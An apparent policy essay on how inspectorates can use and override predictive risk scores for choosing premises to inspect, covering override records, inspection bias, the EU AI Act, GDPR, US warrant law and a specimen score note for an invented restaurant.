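The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked, which might include a defence lawyer's account of someone's ties to the community. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges also became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. An inspector who finds rats in one bakery and then moves every other bakery up the list makes the same mistake.

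The 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for inspectorates, because a bail judge has one legal aim and has often never met the defendant, while an inspector may have several aims and years of contact with a business. But two of the findings should worry a regulator that relies on inspectors' judgement. Most of the judges did worse than the algorithm even though they could see the risk factors, so showing inspectors the factors doesn't guarantee good overrides. Good and bad judges also overrode equally often, so a manager can't tell which inspectors have good judgement by counting their overrides.

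A regulator has to know whose overrides work and why, because banning overrides would lose what its best officers contribute, and allowing all overrides without checks would keep everyone's mistakes.

### The Clean Air Act trial

A planned trial at the US EPA should show how inspectors respond to scores they are free to use or ignore. After the hazardous waste field test, the EPA asked the same researchers for a model to predict violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The researchers estimate that the model could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations.

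J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* outlines a randomised trial in which inspectors would get access to the scores in stages, with those still waiting serving as the comparison group. The researchers plan to measure the effects on inspections and pollution using administrative records and satellite data. The satellite data are particularly useful because they don't depend on where inspectors go or how strict they are.

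The researchers would also survey and interview inspectors before and after the trial about their beliefs, how they choose sites, and what stops them using the scores. The answers could help distinguish between explanations that the Boston pilot left open, such as distrust of the list, habit, or a real conflict with other aims.

The project is part of J-PAL's winter 2026 funding round. J-PAL describes the trial as a proposal and reports no results. J-PAL also doesn't specify whether inspectors will see the reasons for a score. If they all get the same display, the trial will measure the effect of having scores but not the effect of explaining them.

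### What an override record must hold

Data-Smart City Solutions' *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* argues for giving health inspectors more freedom through "documented exceptions". Its writer, Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, wants officials to depart from a rule that doesn't fit the situation and then record the decision and what they did instead. This is enough to hold an officer to account. But an agency that also wants to find out whether the override was a good idea needs more, including much of what the bail researchers had for every case:

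- the premises, the officer and the date
- the score, the factors behind it and the version of the model, as they stood that day
- what the list suggested, what the officer did, and which premises got the visit instead
- whether the reason was a new fact, an error in the data or another aim, with a sentence of detail and the source of any fact
- the officer's own estimate of the chance of failure
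- the result of the inspection, and later the result at any premises that the officer passed over

Officers should fill in everything except the results before the visit, because an officer who finds a blocked drain can easily misremember having smelled it beforehand.

The agency also needs these records, except the reason, for visits where officers followed the list, so that it can compare those visits with the overrides.

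With enough records, the agency can measure the multipliers that officers have been guessing. Suppose that over a year officers move up 200 takeaways, all scored at about 10%, because of the operator's history, and 50 of them fail. That is 25%, so the multiplier is:

(0.25 / 0.75) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 3

If officers also act on a hunch and move up 200 seafood restaurants with the same score, and 20 fail, the multiplier is 1 and the hunch adds nothing. Once the agency knows that operators' history matters, the model's builders can add it as a factor. The builders then have to tell the officers, who would otherwise count it twice.

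Overrides made for a purpose other than finding violations need a different test. If an officer chose a nearby restaurant to reduce driving, the agency should check how much time that saved rather than whether the restaurant failed its inspection. If the officer overrode the score because of an error in the data, someone should correct the data, or the next officer will have to make the same override.

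When officers move premises down the list, it is harder to check whether they were right, because nobody may visit those premises for years. The agency could send an inspector to a random one in ten of them soon afterwards. If officers were right that a group of premises scored at 30% was safer than the model predicted, the failure rate on visits to that group should be well below 30%.

Records of individual officers take much longer to become informative. Suppose an officer moves up 20 premises that each have a score of 10%. On average, two should fail if the officer's reasons are worthless, and five if those reasons indicate triple the odds of failure. But an officer with worthless reasons would find four or more failures about one time in eight, and an officer with the good reasons would find three or fewer more than one time in five. The agency should first pool the records by type of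 reason, and wait for far more than 20 overrides before drawing conclusions about any one officer.

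## What an officer may do with a score, and what the accompanying note should say

An officer visits a restaurant because a model gives it a 35% chance of failing. The kitchen has a fridge that may be slightly too warm and a cleaning record with a few gaps. The score was a good reason to visit, but it can't show whether the fridge is too warm, because the model produced it before the visit.

Officers could use a score in several ways, and it supports some much better than others:

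| Use | Does the score help? | What else the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to visit | Yes | Field knowledge, and a view of the harm a failure would do |
| Choosing what to check there | Only if the model predicts particular faults, or the explanation includes facts to follow up | The last inspection report |
| Finding a breach | No | What the officer sees, measures or reads on the visit |
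| Clearing a business without a visit | No | A visit |

The Norwegian checklist tool was built to help officers choose what to check, so it estimates the chance of a violation for each item. A single score for the whole restaurant does not show where to look. Even with a good checklist, an officer who checks only the predicted items will find only predicted faults, and the next model will have no inspection results to learn from for the rest. A regulator can avoid this by having officers check a short core list of items on every visit.

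### Why a score is not evidence of a breach

Most premises with high scores pass. In the food outlet study by Oldroyd and colleagues, 73% of the outlets in the top group were compliant. Even among premises with a calibrated 90% risk of failing, ten in every hundred would pass, and an officer can't tell from the score which ten.

A reasonable objection to ignoring the score once the officer is inside is that, by Bayes' theorem, a calibrated score improves the estimate when the evidence in the kitchen is ambiguous. Suppose an officer sees a doubtful sign that is three times as common in failing kitchens as in passing ones. The sign raises the chance of failure to 62% in a restaurant with a score of 35%, but only to 14% in one with a score of 5%. An officer who recorded the more likely verdict each time would fail the first restaurant and pass the second on identical evidence.

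The arithmetic is right, but an inspection report records what the officer found at these premises. The owner can challenge a finding by producing a thermometer reading or a receipt, but can't do anything about a score that is high because of the restaurant's opening hours or the census profile of the street. It is better for the officer to treat the 62% as a reason to look harder, for example by measuring the fridge again with a second probe, and then to base the finding on that measurement.

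The Food Standards Agency took the same line when it told councils not to substitute a predicted rating for a real one.

A low score doesn't establish compliance either. In the food outlet study, 16% of the non-compliant outlets fell below the lower cut-off, and a score can also be low because the model lacks data. Under PREDICT, the US import screening system, the FDA does release lines without further review when the rules rate them as relatively low risk. But it does this to allocate reviewers' time, and nobody has found those goods to be safe. A food officer shouldn't close a complaint or cut short an inspection because the score is low.

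### When the score colours the visit

The Food Standards Agency listed "Inspection Bias" among the risks of its tool. The agency worried that inspectors who had seen a predicted rating might form a view of the business before inspecting it. Its safeguards were regular sessions with experts, impact assessments and written guidance, none of which prevented the inspecting officer from seeing the prediction.

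Direct evidence on this effect in inspection is scarce. The closest comes from Ibanez and Toffel, who found that one bad visit had a small effect on the next, though this may reflect alertness as much as expectation. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) found a much larger effect in an experiment with five fingerprint examiners. Each examiner looked again at a pair of prints they had declared a match years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had made a mistaken identification, and four of the five no longer called them a match. But the sample was tiny, and being told about a known error is a far stronger hint than a risk score of 23%.

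An officer who expects faults because of a high score may search the kitchen more thoroughly and find real ones that a quicker visit would have missed, which is good for customers. The officer may also judge borderline faults more harshly, which is unfair to the owner. Both effects make the model look more accurate than it is.

Here is an example of the second effect, with invented figures. A useless model gives 100 kitchens a high score and 100 a low one at random. In each group, 10 kitchens clearly fail, 70 clearly pass and 20 are borderline. Officers who don't know the scores fail half of the borderline kitchens:

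failures in each group = 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20

Officers who do know them fail 70% of the borderline kitchens with high scores and 30% of those with low scores:

high scores: 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24

low scores: 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16

The failure rate is now 50% higher in the high-scoring group, even though the scores contain no information. A regulator who checked the model against these inspections would conclude that it works, and refitting the model on them would build the officers' expectations into its scores as if they were facts about kitchens.

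### Showing the score or withholding it

Withholding scores from inspectors, as Chicago does, reduces the risk of bias. But inspectors can't correct a score they don't see, and they are often the people most likely to know that the database has the wrong owner or business type.

Even without seeing the score, inspectors who know that the list consists of high-risk premises can infer that a restaurant on it scored high. Adding random visits without marking them makes that inference less reliable and provides the independent check on the model described earlier.

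Who should see the score, and when, depends partly on who plans the visit and who carries it out. In a large department, a planner can see the score and the reasons for it, while the inspector gets only the facts to follow up, such as the faults in the last report. In a small council, where the same officer does both jobs, it seems best to show the score at the planning stage and have the officer record measurements and observations before deciding on a rating. Expectations have less influence on measured items such as temperatures than on an overall impression of cleanliness.

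A regulator could test whether seeing the score changes how often officers fail premises. Once the list is fixed, software would randomly select which visiting officers see the score, and the regulator would compare failure rates between the two groups at premises with similar scores. Detecting a rise from 20% to 24%, as in the example, would take about 1,700 visits in each group, which is feasible for a national regulator or for many councils together. Until someone runs such a test, the case for withholding scores rests mainly on caution and on evidence from other fields.

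### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules about what users must know, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 13 requires the provider (usually the developer) to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, and how to interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee.
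- Article 26 requires the deployer, such as an inspectorate, to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't mention the opposite failure, unwarranted distrust.

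These duties probably apply to few inspection scores. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on a closed list of uses in eight areas, and ranking premises for inspection isn't on that list. The nearest area is law enforcement, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret narrowly. For example, they exclude a customs system that estimates whether goods break rules on matters such as food safety, product safety or waste, because it flags non-compliance rather than detecting crimes. The same reasoning seems to apply to a hygiene score for restaurants. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, so the final version could differ.

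An inspectorate that also investigates crimes must check more closely whether its system is high-risk, because that depends on the system's intended function, not the authority's name. To decide whether an offence is criminal, courts consider its nature and the severity of the penalty, as well as how national law classifies it. The system must also match one of the listed uses, and those closest to inspection concern natural persons (human beings rather than companies). A model that ranks suspected individuals for a criminal investigation into illegal dumping could be high-risk, but a map of places where dumping is likely would not be if it uses no personal data.

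The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But in one of its examples, a credit score for an unincorporated business falls outside the rules when the system uses only business data. By analogy, a score based on a café's menu and opening hours would probably not be an assessment of its owner, but one based on the owner's personal record might be.

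An inspectorate can't avoid the rules just by having an officer make the final decision, because the draft states that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people.

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

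Two provisions apply to ordinary inspection models that use AI. One requires every organisation deploying AI to take measures to help its staff understand it. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and nobody now has to guarantee any particular level of AI literacy. An inspectorate that gave its officers only a user guide could probably argue that it had complied.

Under the other provision, the European Union now allows deployers of any AI system to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The provision specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, a feedback problem that inspection models have. A regulator could therefore have a legal basis, under strict safeguards, for checking whether its area factors stand in for ethnicity, although the provision doesn't require it to check.

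### When the business is a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so a score for a restaurant chain is usually outside it, but a score for a baker who trades under her own name is likely to be personal data. Some food businesses have a private home as their registered address, so the Food Standards Agency left those addresses out of the pilot version of its tool.

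Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It may apply even when an officer chooses whom to visit, because of a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay, while lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it.

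When a national agency scores businesses for councils, one body produces the score and another acts on it, as in the SCHUFA case. If councils simply work down the list in order, the score may be the real decision. It is less clear whether an earlier inspection affects the owner significantly enough. Food businesses have to accept inspections anyway, so a visit in March rather than June probably doesn't qualify. Refusing a permit because of a score would be much closer to SCHUFA.

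The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has relaxed the UK's version of the rule, but it still matters whether a human was meaningfully involved. Override records would help to show this. A low override rate doesn't prove that officers are accepting the list without scrutiny, since the list may be good. A record of what officers considered is better evidence of their involvement than a policy document.

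### Transparency records in Britain

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what public bodies should publish about an algorithm, including its purpose, data and risks, and the part humans play. Government policy, rather than statute, requires central departments and some other national bodies to use it. For councils it is optional, so a council that buys its own scoring tool could publish nothing about it.

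The Food Standards Agency's record for the hygiene tool followed this standard. The record is useful to researchers and journalists, but it describes the model in general, so an officer can't learn anything from it about a particular café. Owners had no separate way to challenge their place on the list, though the agency said the existing appeals process would still cover a rating after an inspection.

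### Neutral plans for US inspections

In the United States, a score can matter when an inspector applies for a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence that the employer has broken a rule, as long as the workplace meets reasonable standards for choosing where to inspect. The court left room for different rules under other statutes, so the decision doesn't automatically cover restaurants or waste sites.

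As quoted in Ballotpedia's *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the court objected to leaving officers in the field with nearly unlimited freedom over whom to search and when. A warrant should show that the inspection follows a plan with "specific neutral criteria". Later courts have accepted quite simple plans. A Department of Justice brief cites one ruling that approved choosing manufacturers with high rates of injuries that caused lost workdays, and another that approved random selection.

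A predictive score could meet this standard, because the regulator sets the rule in advance and applies it to every workplace. But a judge would need to see the criteria, and a model may contain hundreds of decision trees, too many to explain one by one in court. The regulator should at least be able to state the event the model predicts, the factors it uses, the cut-off, and the version that put this workplace on the list. If any factors stand in for the owner's ethnicity, the plan would be hard to call neutral.

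Including complaints in a score may also be a problem. In *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, a federal appeals court rejected a plan in which an employee's complaint helped trigger a search of the entire workplace. It isn't clear how a court would treat a score that includes complaints as one factor among many.

An officer who overrides the score and moves a firm up the list because of a photograph of an unguarded saw may have specific evidence for a warrant. Overriding it on a hunch is the kind of discretion that worried the court.

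A dispute over a poultry plant in Georgia shows the difference between risk and evidence. OSHA came to the Mar-Jac plant after a worker was injured, and wanted to widen its inspection, relying partly on a regional programme aimed at 16 hazards common in poultry processing. A district court threw out the warrant in *Order Approving RR and Granting Motion to Quash* (2016), adopting a magistrate judge's finding that the programme was not a neutral plan as applied to Mar-Jac. An appeals court upheld the result in 2018. OSHA had also pointed to the plant's injury records, but the court reasoned that a hazard isn't the same as a violation. A high predicted number of injuries doesn't establish a violation either.

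### Scores that aren't officially AI

US federal agencies also have rules for their own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It requires agencies to test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators, ensure human oversight and provide a way to appeal.

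PREDICT appears to fall outside these rules. On the US health department's 2026 privacy form for the system, the FDA answered "No" to the question of whether PREDICT uses AI tools or technologies. The same form describes a rules engine that produces risk scores and percentile rankings through "algorithmic analysis of multiple factors". The FDA's answer is consistent with the memorandum, which excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on human-written rules. The preamble to the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction.

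If the FDA replaced PREDICT's rules with a random forest that did the same job, the new system would count as AI and might need all those safeguards. The current system apparently doesn't, even though its reviewers face many of the same problems as users of a learned model.

The distinction makes some sense, because staff can at least read a rule and argue with it. But what an officer needs to know depends on what the score is used for, so a regulator would do better to set its own duties for any score that helps decide whom to inspect.

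### Fact sheets for the people using a model

A useful format for the note comes from medicine. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "model facts" label for clinicians, with a sepsis prediction model as the example. It works like the label on a medicine. It lists the outcome the model predicts, the patients it is for, the data behind it and its measured performance, followed by directions and warnings. The warnings are the most original part because they cover which decisions the model should not support and when to stop using it.

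The Food Standards Agency's user guide was the nearest equivalent for inspectors, but the agency's public record shows more of what a label would contain:

| What a label would give | What the agency's record gives |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Predicted rating and "compliant", without defining "compliant" |
| Where the model applies | Businesses awaiting their first inspection |
| Data | Three sources, but no dates for the inspections |
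| Performance | Nothing |
| Directions | Combine the predictions with local knowledge |
| Warnings | Don't replace a real rating, and don't set priorities from the prediction alone |
| When to stop using it | Nothing |

The agency described the tool's permitted uses well but its performance poorly. Article 13 of the AI Act would require accuracy figures for a high-risk system, and an inspectorate could voluntarily adopt the article's list of required information.

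A label describes a model, so officers need to read it only once per version. They also need a shorter note about each premises they deal with.

### A specimen note for one restaurant

This note is for an invented restaurant, with invented figures. It is meant for the officer who plans the visit.

| The Copper Pan, 14 Mill Street | Note of 5 October 2026, model version 3 |
|---|---|
| Score | 23% chance of a hygiene rating of 2 or lower, if we inspect by 31 December. |
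| What that means | About 23 in 100 restaurants with this score get such a rating. For all restaurants on the list, it is 7 in 100. |
| Main factors | Rating of 2 in May 2024, under the current owner (multiplies the odds by 3). Open after 11 p.m. (by 1.2). Area information (by 1.1), which is not evidence about this restaurant. Without it, the score is 21%. |
| Dates | Model uses inspections up to 31 March 2026. Facts about this restaurant updated 1 September 2026. |
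| Last check | Of 400 restaurants scored at 20% to 25% last year, 90 got a rating of 2 or lower. We chose them at random from that band. |
| Known gaps | No complaints data since July. Nothing on refits, staff changes or the owner's other businesses. |
| Use it to | Decide when to visit. Look up the 2024 report and plan which faults to check again. |
| Do not use it to | Give a rating, record a breach, skip a visit that is due or dismiss a complaint. |
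| If you disagree | Change the order. Before the visit, record why (new fact, data error or other aim), your own estimate out of 100, and where you went instead. |

The factors multiply the base-rate odds, so an officer or analyst can check the score:

0.07 / 0.93 × 3 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 0.30, and 0.30 / 1.30 ≈ 23%

The note gives no band such as "high risk". At 23%, the restaurant will probably pass, even though it is more than three times as likely to fail as the average one on the list. A red label would convey only the higher risk. The note gives a date and an owner for the 2024 rating because an officer can look those up. The line on gaps matters most for field knowledge. It lets an officer who heard a complaint in August add it to the estimate without counting it twice.

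A department that withholds scores from inspectors could give them only the 2024 report and the list of faults to check again. Whether or not inspectors see the scores, the regulator should test the note on a few officers with the comprehension tasks described earlier before adopting it, since a note that seems clear to the model's builders may confuse other readers.

The council should also write the note knowing that the owner may one day read it, through a request for personal data or in a dispute over a rating. If the note cites "area information", the council would then need to give the owner a better explanation than a multiplier of 1.1.
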